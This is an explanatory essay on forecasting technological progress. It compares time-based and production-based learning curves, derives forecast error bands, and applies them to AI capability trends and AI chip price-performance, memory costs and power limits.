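Defenders of Moore's law can cite *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015), which examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without commercial production. They attribute the gains to research and development, which created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. A law based on cumulative commercial production cannot explain these gains, since N stays at zero throughout the period.

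These cases show that commercial production is not necessary for progress, but not how much it contributes after a product goes on sale. Funk and Magee say this needs further research. They also picked technologies that did improve, so we can't use their sample to estimate how often technologies stagnate until production starts.

Someone who favours Wright's law could answer that laboratories also gain experience, by building prototypes. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a stand-in for all the effort put into a technology. This reading is reasonable, but it weakens the law, because if any kind of effort counts, a forecast of units sold may miss the effort that matters. Singh and colleagues also cite Magee and co-workers' finding that performance continued to improve exponentially in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They take this to mean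 that the time trend does not depend on effort, though a patent count is an indirect measure of effort.

A better argument for production as the driver is that expected sales can encourage research. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of a chemical manufacturer by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which found that costs tracked experience most closely for products with their own research projects. Expected sales gave the company a reason to fund that research, so a large order could lower costs even if workers learned nothing on the factory floor.

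Moore's law has a similar gap, because the passage of time does not lower costs by itself. Time stands in for influences such as better tools from other industries and advances in basic science. It works as a driver when those influences continue regardless of how many units the industry itself makes.

### What to count as production in AI

An aircraft factory makes aircraft, so the unit is obvious. In AI, there are at least four quantities that a forecaster could accumulate.

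| Quantity | How it might lower costs | Forecast it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | Manufacturers find and remove defects | Cost of making a chip | Chips change from one generation to the next |
| Computation used in training | Developers learn which methods work at large scale | Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods can also attract money for larger training runs |
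| Tokens served | Providers learn to keep chips busy and waste less computation | Cost of serving models of a fixed quality | Low prices increase use |
| Experiments run | Researchers find out which ideas work | Algorithmic efficiency | Companies seldom publish counts, and experiments vary greatly in size |

None of these gives a forecast of test scores or task length by itself. Wright's law describes the cost of producing a unit, and a test score is not a unit of production.

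Counting chips and counting the computing power they provide can lead to very different results. Suppose buyers spend the same amount on chips every year while price-performance improves at k = 0.35. The computing power shipped then also grows at 0.35, so k/g = 1 and the learning rate is 50%. This would happen even if none of the progress came from experience in making chips. The same is true of any product on which total spending is constant, and hard disk drives and transistors come close to that. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, annual production of hard disk drives grew at almost exactly the rate at which their cost fell, and production of transistors grew only somewhat faster. The high learning rates of both products are therefore poor evidence that production experience lowered their cost.

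The same problem would affect an experience curve for tokens. If the cost of a fixed result falls at k = 2.6, as Roodman and Bye found, and spending on it triples every year (a rate of 1.1), the quantity grows at 3.7. That gives b = 0.70 and a learning rate of 38%, the same as for DRAM. The spending figure is hypothetical, but two growth rates with no causal connection can produce a believable learning rate.

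If developers use five times as much training computation each year as the year before, the latest year accounts for 80% of the total to date. Cumulative computation then closely tracks annual computation, which makes Wright's law hard to distinguish from Goddard's. One small advantage is that missing records from the early years barely affect the total, unlike in the milk case.

Experiments are probably closest to what improves algorithms, but they are a form of research effort, and the link between effort and progress needs its own model.

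### Choosing a driver for a forecast

Time is the sensible default for forecasting what a technology will cost in, say, three years if production is likely to keep growing at about its past rate. A time-based forecast requires one fitted rate and no forecast of production. Lafond and colleagues likewise recommend Moore's law, the time-based model, for business-as-usual forecasts.

A forecast based only on time cannot show the effect of a change in production, such as a government order for a million chips or a fall in investment that halts the construction of data centres. For these questions, the best driver is the production variable closest to the cost being forecast: chips shipped for the cost of making chips, and tokens served for the cost of running models. For algorithms, training computation is usually easier to estimate than experiments, but its causal link to algorithmic progress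 is so uncertain that a forecast based on it is better treated as a scenario.

It is worth calculating both forecasts whenever the recent growth of production differs from its average over the fitted period. A forecaster can also mix them by setting time's share of past progress in advance, which avoids the overfitting that ruined Nordhaus's formula in the hindcasts. If time accounts for a share w of the old rate k, and the growth of cumulative production changes from g to g′, the new rate is

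k′ = k · [w + (1 − w) · g′/g]

In the earlier example, halving g with w = 0.5 lowers k from 0.30 to 0.225, and cost after five years is 32% of its starting value. Setting w to the wartime shares of 33% and 60% gives costs of 37% and 30%, respectively. But those shares come from weapons that factories built to largely fixed designs, whereas AI chips and models change constantly, so for AI it is safer to use the full range of 22% to 47%.

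## Fitting the rate and putting an error band on the forecast

A fitted rate is an estimate from a limited number of noisy years, so a forecast needs an error band as well as a central value. The width of the band should depend on whether the effects of an unusual year last. A brief shortage may raise prices only temporarily, or a setback may shift the whole later path.

### Passing noise or lasting shocks

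Let y be the natural logarithm of performance (for a cost, use output per dollar). The traditional method is to fit a straight line by regression:

y(t) = y(0) + k·t + e(t)

Here e(t) is noise that affects only year t. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + k + n(t)

In this model, each year starts where the last one ended. The technology improves by k, plus or minus a shock n(t), and each shock carries over into all later years.

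Suppose a technology's performance is now half its trend value. The regression forecast returns to the trend line next year, which would require performance to more than double in a year. The random walk forecast starts from the current level, so five years out it is still half the regression forecast.

Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average in their tests, especially over short horizons. Most of their records are too short for standard statistical tests to tell the two kinds of noise apart. The random walk also makes the forecast error grow with the horizon, whereas under the regression model, someone who knew the true slope would be as sure about year 20 as about year 1.

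To estimate k, take the average of the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel, which leaves

k̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

where the hat marks an estimate. The forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + k̂·τ. Only the first and last points affect it, so one odd measurement at either end can shift the whole forecast. The points in between help to estimate K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. (Capital K is the size of the shocks, and lower-case k is still the improvement rate.)

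### How the error grows

The actual value minus the forecast is

τ·(k − k̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The future shocks each have variance K², and there are τ of them, so together they contribute K²·τ. The estimate k̂ is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives K²·τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

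error variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew k exactly. The τ²/m term comes from extrapolating with a slightly wrong estimate of k. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, the error in k adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the 95% band runs from the central forecast divided by F to the central forecast multiplied by F, where

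F = exp[1.96 · K · √(τ + τ²/m)]

For a technology with K = 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and m = 16, a forecast five years ahead has τ + τ²/m = 5 + 25/16 = 6.56. The square root is 2.56, and 1.96 × 0.15 × 2.56 = 0.75, so F = e^0.75, or about 2.1.

A short, noisy AI series might have K = 0.5 and m = 4. Then τ + τ²/m = 5 + 25/4 = 11.25, and F is about 27. If the fitted rate were k = 0.69, the central forecast would be a 32-fold improvement, and the band would run from almost no improvement to more than 800-fold.

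This band is still too narrow, because K is also an estimate. Four yearly changes may be similar by chance and make the technology look steadier than it is. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails when m is small. The multiplier 1.96 becomes 2.13 for m = 16 and 3.18 for m = 4. For m = 4, F rises from 27 to about 210.

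Releasing more models in the same years does not solve this problem, because under the random walk the precision of k̂ depends on the number of years the data span. Twelve AI models released over three years count as m = 3 in the τ²/m term, though the extra models do improve the estimate of K.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

A bad year often continues into the next one. Averaging prices over each calendar year can also make successive changes look alike. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include part of the previous year's shock:

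y(t) − y(t−1) = k + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

If θ = 0.63, 63% of this year's new shock v(t) is added again next year. The error variance becomes

K² · A* / (1 + θ²)

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²]·(τ + τ²/m)

For long records and horizons, Lafond and colleagues give a simpler version: multiply the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, this nearly doubles it. The full formula gives these values of F for the two cases:

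| Method | K = 0.15, m = 16 | K = 0.5, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 2.1 | 27 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in K | 2.3 | 210 |
| Allowing for persistent shocks | 2.7 | 64 |
| Allowing for both | 2.9 | 850 |

The bottom-right figure is rough, because the formula is only approximate when θ is not zero and m is small. In practice, it means four noisy yearly changes give almost no information about where a technology will be in five years.

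### Testing the band on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting on 53 technologies. They took every run of six consecutive years (m = 5), estimated k and K from those years alone, and forecast each later year on record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the K from the same six years so that they could compare errors for steady products such as milk with errors for erratic ones such as DNA sequencing. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they judged the errors against simulated data sets with the same structure.

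The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts. But when the formula left out persistent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made them match.

That agreement is partly expected, since Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. When they averaged the θ of individual technologies, they got 0.25, which makes the band too narrow. The higher value may compensate for something the model omits, such as rates that change over time. Still, the single value 0.63 fitted the errors at twenty different horizons, and it is the safer choice for a published band.

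Farmer and Lafond also found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the longest they examined in detail (m = 16), so throwing away old data is usually a mistake. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Across the sample, K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76·k, which can help check a K estimated from only a few points. But no technology in the sample improved faster than k = 0.84, so applying the relationship to AI prices, for which Roodman and Bye estimate k = 2.6, would be a guess.

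For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, with k = 0.10, K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63. From a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, the central forecast for 2030 is $0.15, with a 95% band from $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### The band when production is the driver

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, for which they derived the error variance

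S² · (τ + G²/Σx²)

where S is the standard deviation of the shocks, x is each past year's growth in log cumulative production, and G is its total growth over the forecast period. If production keeps growing at a constant rate, G²/Σx² equals τ²/m, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. If growth doubles, that term quadruples, because any error in Wright's exponent b now applies to twice as much growth. Irregular production in the past helps, since it makes b easier to estimate.

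They tested this on 51 technologies, again with m = 5 and horizons of up to 20 years. The errors were compatible with the formula when they set the persistence of shocks to 0.19, the average of the individual estimates.

Like Nagy and colleagues, they took later production as known. If log cumulative production at the end of the period is uncertain, with a standard deviation of s, the error variance rises by about b²·s². In their solar data, b = 0.38 and S = 0.145, with 40 yearly changes. With production known, the simplified formula gives F = 2.2 at five years, slightly better than 2.3 for Moore's law. If production could easily be double or half the expected amount (s = 0.69), F rises to 2.6, and Wright's law no longer does better than Moore's law. This calculation assumes that errors in production are independent of shocks to cost, which is doubtful when low prices increase sales.

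### Measurement error in AI series

An AI model's capability is harder to observe than the price of a solar module. METR, a non-profit research organization, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

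Measurement error of this kind is passing noise, as in the regression model. If METR overestimates one model, the change from the previous model looks too big and the change to the next looks too small. If a forecaster used one model a year, and each model's estimate had an independent error of a factor of two, steady progress would appear to have K = 0.5. The actual effect is smaller because METR's errors are correlated between models. A forecaster who knows the size of the measurement error can subtract its contribution from K² and start the forecast from a level fitted to several recent models instead of only the last one.

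Revisions to the data can also change the fitted rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Lowering the last point of a three-year record by 20% reduces k̂ by 0.07 if the first point stays the same.

Taking logarithms also treats equal multiples as equal steps, which may be wrong for task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fitting one k across both ranges therefore averages over steps of unequal difficulty.

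### A procedure for fitting and forecasting

Suppose a hypothetical technology scores 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 3.8 and 4.5 on some measure of performance in five successive years.

1. Take natural logarithms: 0, 0.47, 0.69, 1.34 and 1.50.
2. Subtract each value from the next, which gives changes of 0.47, 0.22, 0.64 and 0.17. (If the dates are irregular, a gap of d years has an expected change of k·d and a variance of K²·d.)
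3. Average the changes to get k = 0.38. Their standard deviation, dividing by m − 1, is K = 0.22.
4. Extend the rate from the last point. After five years, performance is 4.5·e^(5k), or about 29.
5. Hindcast. With a long record, refit the model at each past date and count how many later values fall inside the 95% band. Five points are too few for this, but Farmer and Lafond's relationship between K and k suggests a K of about 0.31, so these four changes may understate the noise.
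6. Publish the band along with k, K, m and the assumed θ. With the Student multiplier and θ = 0, F is 10.5, so the band runs from 2.8 to 310.

The bottom of that band is below today's 4.5, so the five points are consistent with a decline. A smooth curve through them would hide that.

### Breaks, survivors and limits

The formula assumes that k stays constant. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 1.0 halfway through the record. The fitted rate is then 0.75, and if the new rate lasts, the five-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.5. Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, so their observed errors reflect breaks of the usual size and frequency. But the method cannot predict when a break will occur.

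The trend in AI capabilities may have had a break recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecaster who fits only the years since a suspected break gets a more up-to-date rate but has less data, so m is smaller and the band should widen.

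Selection also makes the hindcasts look too accurate. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to exclude the 13 without significant improvement, which nobody could have done at the time of the early forecasts. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it will turn out like solar modules or like nuclear power. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

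The formula doesn't account for physical limits. Coal plants turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that even a rise to two-thirds of the theoretical limit would only double output per tonne, a gain that solar modules make in about seven and a half years. A forecaster should work out when the trend would reach any known limit and not extend it past that date.

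### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Many individual methods follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. The early part of a sigmoid is almost exactly exponential, so data from that part reveal little about where the ceiling is. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true, but calls it an annoying talking point about AI. The slogan is a problem for forecasters because it gives no date for the slowdown.

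A technology can keep improving after each method levels off if new methods keep arriving. Suppose each method multiplies performance by ten before levelling off, and a new one arrives every four years. Performance then rises tenfold every four years on average, so k = ln(10)/4 = 0.58. On a logarithmic axis, the methods' S-curves appear only as ripples around a straight line. If new methods start arriving every eight years, k falls to 0.29.

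*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a related result for a fixed number of sigmoids multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points (where each curve stops getting steeper). In the paper's simplified units, each sigmoid adds 1 to the overall growth rate in its early phase. Five of them give a rate of 5, which drops by about 1 each time one levels off, until the last one does and progress stops. Growth at a constant rate therefore requires a new sigmoid for every one that levels off.

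They applied the idea to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A single sigmoid fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their second model multiplies a sigmoid for basic capability, with an inflection point in November 2024, by a term containing a sigmoid for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026.

The fits are weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues had too few models to test their forecasts on unseen data, and their curves have more adjustable parameters than an exponential. The single sigmoid also minimizes errors in the horizon instead of its logarithm, so the few newest models dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and say that the outcome depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

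Later results count against the single sigmoid, whose ceiling is only twice its height at the inflection point. Nguyen and Fithian, whose version of METR's chart extends to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still describe the growth as exponential. These results don't count against the two-part model, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

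## Forecasting AI hardware

Computing hardware has a long enough record to show whether fitted rates stay constant over decades. The cost of a calculation has fallen since the nineteenth century, but the fitted rate k has ranged from almost zero to 0.74.

### Computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to personal computers, and compared them with a person calculating by hand. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, which gives an average k of 0.19. The rate differed greatly between periods:

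| Period | k (fall in cost) |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.01 |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 |

The first break came around 1944, as electronic circuits began to replace moving parts. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when or why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Over the whole period from 1945 to 1980, k was 0.37. A forecast made in 1980 by extending that rate would have been for a 1,600-fold fall in cost by 2000. Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1980 is 0.64, which gives a 360,000-fold fall, so the forecast would have underestimated the fall by a factor of about 220.

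Energy efficiency seemed to improve more steadily. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, combined Nordhaus's data with measurements of power use. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 (k = 0.44), and they expected this trend to continue.

Computing's energy efficiency had already stopped improving at the earlier rate. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that reanalyzing the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000 (k = 0.27). Fitting a single line to all 63 years had hidden nine years of slower improvement. Over a decade, the faster rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the slower one 14-fold.

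### When smaller transistors stopped saving power

Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, a pattern in which smaller transistors were faster and also used less power. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance · voltage² · clock speed

where capacitance is the charge it has to move per volt and clock speed is the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30%. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage both fell to 0.7 of their old values, while clock speed rose by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.49 of its old value. Each transistor also took up 0.49 of the old area, so a square millimetre of silicon gave off no more heat than before while doing almost three times as much work.

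Voltage eventually stopped falling because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. With voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Chipmakers mostly stopped raising clock speeds and turned to other design changes, such as putting several processing cores on one chip, as DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* describes.

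Many cores suit AI because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, work that thousands of cores can share. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds no significant change in the clock speed of AI chips since 2010, although their performance rose steadily.

### Current rates for AI chips

Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do large numbers of calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the GPUs that account for most spending on AI chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

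In August 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits, so Epoch measured performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Price-performance rose 49% a year (k = 0.40), with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

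The other rates in this table come from Epoch's 2023 study of chips released since 2010. "32-bit" refers to the number format that was standard before AI developers adopted shorter ones.

| Measure | Period | Chips | Doubling time in years (90% interval) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 24 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 0.40 |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 33 | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 0.33 |
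| Speed, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 45 | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 0.30 |
| Computation per joule, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 43 | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 0.23 |
| Memory capacity | 2010–2023 | 47 | 4 (3–6) | 0.17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2010–2023 | 47 | 4 (3–5) | 0.17 |

Estimates of price-performance also depend on what counts as the price. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to k = 0.26. Epoch AI built the underlying data series from the price of each GPU plus its share of the server's price.

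Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives k = 0.34 for the energy efficiency of leading chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year, so a forecaster should try both rates.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. When it lags behind computing speed, the cores spend more time waiting for data, so peak speed can overstate how many users a chip can serve. Relying on peak speed can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which takes memory and communication between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

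### How steady is the 49%?

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The record therefore covers little more than one change of generation, starting during slow growth and ending just after a rapid rise. Estimating k from the first and last points alone gives 0.33, or 40% growth a year.

Most of the jump came from buyers switching to newer chips. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, the GB300, offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, the company's main chip of 2023, and already made up 53% of spending. Once nearly everyone has switched, average performance per dollar can't rise much further until a better chip goes on sale.

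A comparison over a longer period further supports the 49% annual rate. Epoch estimates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which over roughly nine years also gives k = 0.40. But some of the improvements made in those nine years can be made only once.

### Gains that recur and gains that don't

The number of transistors on an AI chip doubled every 2.9 years in Epoch's 2023 data (k = 0.24, from 42 chips). If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, this growth accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in 32-bit speed. Transistor counts have grown for decades, although sustaining that growth has taken more and more researchers. Making chips larger can add few further transistors, because the machines that print chips can't make a single piece of silicon, or die, bigger than 858 square millimetres.

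Shorter number formats have little speed left to offer. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The H100, for example, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 is three halvings, so it makes a chip roughly eight times faster. Epoch sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Its 49% rate mostly excludes this gain because the rate is based on speed multiplied by the number of bits, but a simple count of operations per second includes it.

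Tensor cores, which are specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, gave another large boost in speed. The H100 is about 15 times as fast with tensor cores and 16-bit numbers as it is on ordinary 32-bit calculations. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two, which leaves about 7.5 for the tensor cores and related design changes. Designers can keep refining tensor cores, but they can't repeat the gain from switching to them.

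Packaging joins several dies, including memory, into one unit. It gets around the limit on die size and can improve with each generation. But two dies use twice as much silicon as one, so packaging improves performance per chip more than performance per dollar.

Faster connections between chips reduce the time that chips spend waiting for one another. The standard connection, PCIe, improved from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023 (k = 0.12), while Nvidia's NVLink reaches 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. Connections can keep getting faster, but the benefit is limited by the chip's peak speed. Epoch estimates that AI training typically runs at 20% to 70% of that peak, so a developer at 40% could speed up training by at most a factor of 2.5 by reducing waiting.

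A fitted rate combines lasting and one-time gains. Suppose a chip's raw speed improves at a lasting k of 0.30, and shorter number formats add a further factor of eight over the nine years on record. The fitted rate is 0.30 + ln(8)/9 = 0.53, which forecasts a 14-fold improvement over the next five years. If shorter formats provide no further gain, the actual improvement will be 4.5-fold. A forecaster can avoid this error by removing the one-time factor from the old data, fitting the rest, and adding back only the part of the one-time gain still to come.

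### Clusters of chips

Large AI systems train on clusters of many thousands of connected chips, and a cluster's performance can grow faster than that of its individual chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, April 2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied more than 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025. They found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year (k = 0.92), while power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. The investment firm BOND attributes the performance growth equally to more chips and better chips, at 1.6-fold a year each, in its slide deck *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Epoch.

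Dividing 2.5 by 2 shows that performance per dollar and performance per watt both improved 1.25-fold a year (k = 0.22). That is well below the rate of 0.40 for chip purchases since 2023. The two datasets cover different years and measure performance differently, but the rate for chips alone may be unreliable for forecasting the cost of a whole cluster.

In November 2026, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the AI developer SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that its computing power equals that of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record kept to the earlier trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, it would reach about 4.4 million by then, so Hyperion alone would leave it slightly below trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for electrical power at a single data centre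 has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is 2.3-fold growth a year, a little faster than for the clusters in Pilz's data.

### A five-year forecast

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by bits). If that grows 49% a year, it will increase by a factor of 1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3, to about 10 trillion, by the end of 2030. Performance that cost $1 million in late 2025 would then cost about $136,000.

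Epoch's 36% to 66% interval implies a range of 4.7- to 12.6-fold, which is too narrow for a forecast because it leaves out future shocks. The record spans m = 2.75 years, and Epoch's quarterly figures imply shocks of K = 0.19, so the error formula from the previous section gives a 95% band of 1.8- to 30-fold. But the big gains came in consecutive quarters, so the shocks were not independent and the true K is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between k and K suggests a K of about 0.32, which widens the band to 0.7- to 80-fold, a range that includes a decline.

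A longer record narrows the band. In Epoch's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s (k = 0.28). With m = 14 and K = 0.23, the central forecast is a fourfold improvement, and the band runs from 1.2- to 13-fold. The fourfold forecast draws on more generations of chips, while the 7.3-fold forecast better reflects what buyers purchased. It makes sense to plan for an improvement between the two and reserve the wider band for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

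### Limits on power

If computation per dollar improves faster than computation per joule, each dollar buys chips that use more electricity:

k(watts per dollar) = k(computation per dollar) − k(computation per joule)

With rates of 0.40 and 0.34, watts per dollar grow at 0.06 a year. The same budget would buy chips in 2030 that draw about 36% more power than those it bought in 2025. If energy efficiency improves only 29% a year, they would draw twice as much power as the 2025 chips.

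Electricity is cheap compared with the chips. An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, so running one at that power for four years takes about 24,500 kilowatt-hours. At a hypothetical eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $2,000, not counting cooling. The chip cost about $26,000 in 2025.

Getting a power connection is the bigger problem. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If price-performance improves 49% a year, a company whose chips sit unused for a year without power could have bought the same performance for a third less at the end of that year. Chip price-performance leaves out this cost because it is measured when companies buy the chips.

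Physical limits on energy use are much further away. In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could theoretically become 10¹¹ times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved 40,000-fold since then, which left a factor of 2.5 million. At one doubling every 2.6 years, reaching Feynman's limit would take another 55 years.

### Memory and suppliers' margins

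AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies HBM and packaging, rather than the dies that do the calculations, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the computing dies' share stayed at about 13% to 14%.

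This resembles the problem that Asher found in aircraft, where the component that improved most slowly took up a growing share of the work. If memory keeps getting cheaper more slowly than computation, the whole chip's rate of improvement will move towards that of memory. Some of the increase, though, is because newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI gives 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's B300 and 141 for the older H200.

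To see how much a shortage could matter, compare what the parts cost with what buyers paid. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, including $32 billion on HBM. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, adding up Epoch's quarterly figures. Memory was therefore about 16% of the final price. (The calculation is rough, because the spending total also includes some Chinese chips.)

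If memory prices double and chip designers pass on only the extra cost, chip prices rise about 16%, which cancels between four and five months of progress at k = 0.40. If designers instead keep the same percentage markup, chip prices rise 62%, which cancels about 14 months. If memory still costs twice as much in 2030 as the trend assumes, the 7.3-fold forecast would drop to 6.3-fold in the first case and 4.5-fold in the second.

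Falling margins could instead raise k. Buyers in 2025 paid about 3.8 times the cost of the components. If competition brought this down to twice the cost over five years, it would add 0.13 a year to k. The ratio for 2024, calculated the same way, was 5.5. On those figures, falling markups produced more than half of the 91% gain in price-performance between 2024 and 2025. That estimate is fragile, because companies make chips before they sell them and the price and cost totals cover different sets of chips, but it is a good reason not to treat the whole gain as technical progress.

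Performance per dollar depends heavily on which price is used. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. An outside customer renting a TPU would probably get a smaller advantage.

### Rising prices in 2026

Prices of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose sharply in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion spending plan for the 2026 financial year to higher component prices, and that Meta raised its plan by $10 billion for the same reason. The memory shortage also affected other industries, and in June American trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers and others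 asked the Trump administration to address it, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

These figures show that components became more expensive, but not how much the prices of finished AI chips rose or how rental prices changed. Epoch's price-performance series doesn't show this either, because it ends in 2025 and gives every chip a single price, except for the H100 line. Even an updated series would miss a price rise on an existing chip unless Epoch changed that method.

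If chip prices rose 20% during 2026 and the chips on sale did not improve, adding that year to the record would lower the endpoint estimate of k from 0.33 to 0.20. If prices rose by the same amount but the chips improved by 49%, the estimate would be 0.30.

Neither number is necessarily a better guide to the next five years. If the shortage ends and prices return to their old path, the 2026 price is temporary. A forecast that starts from that price and also uses the lower k counts the shortage twice, so it will be too pessimistic about both the starting price and the rate of improvement. If memory stays expensive, the forecast should start from the higher price, but a one-time rise is no reason to expect slower progress every year afterwards. A better method is to fit k with memory prices held constant and add the shortage as a separate assumption.

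Rental prices need a separate data series from chip purchase prices because they also include electricity, buildings and the cloud provider's margin. A provider can raise rental prices on chips it bought years ago. A company that rents computing power could therefore face rising costs while the price-performance of new chips keeps improving.

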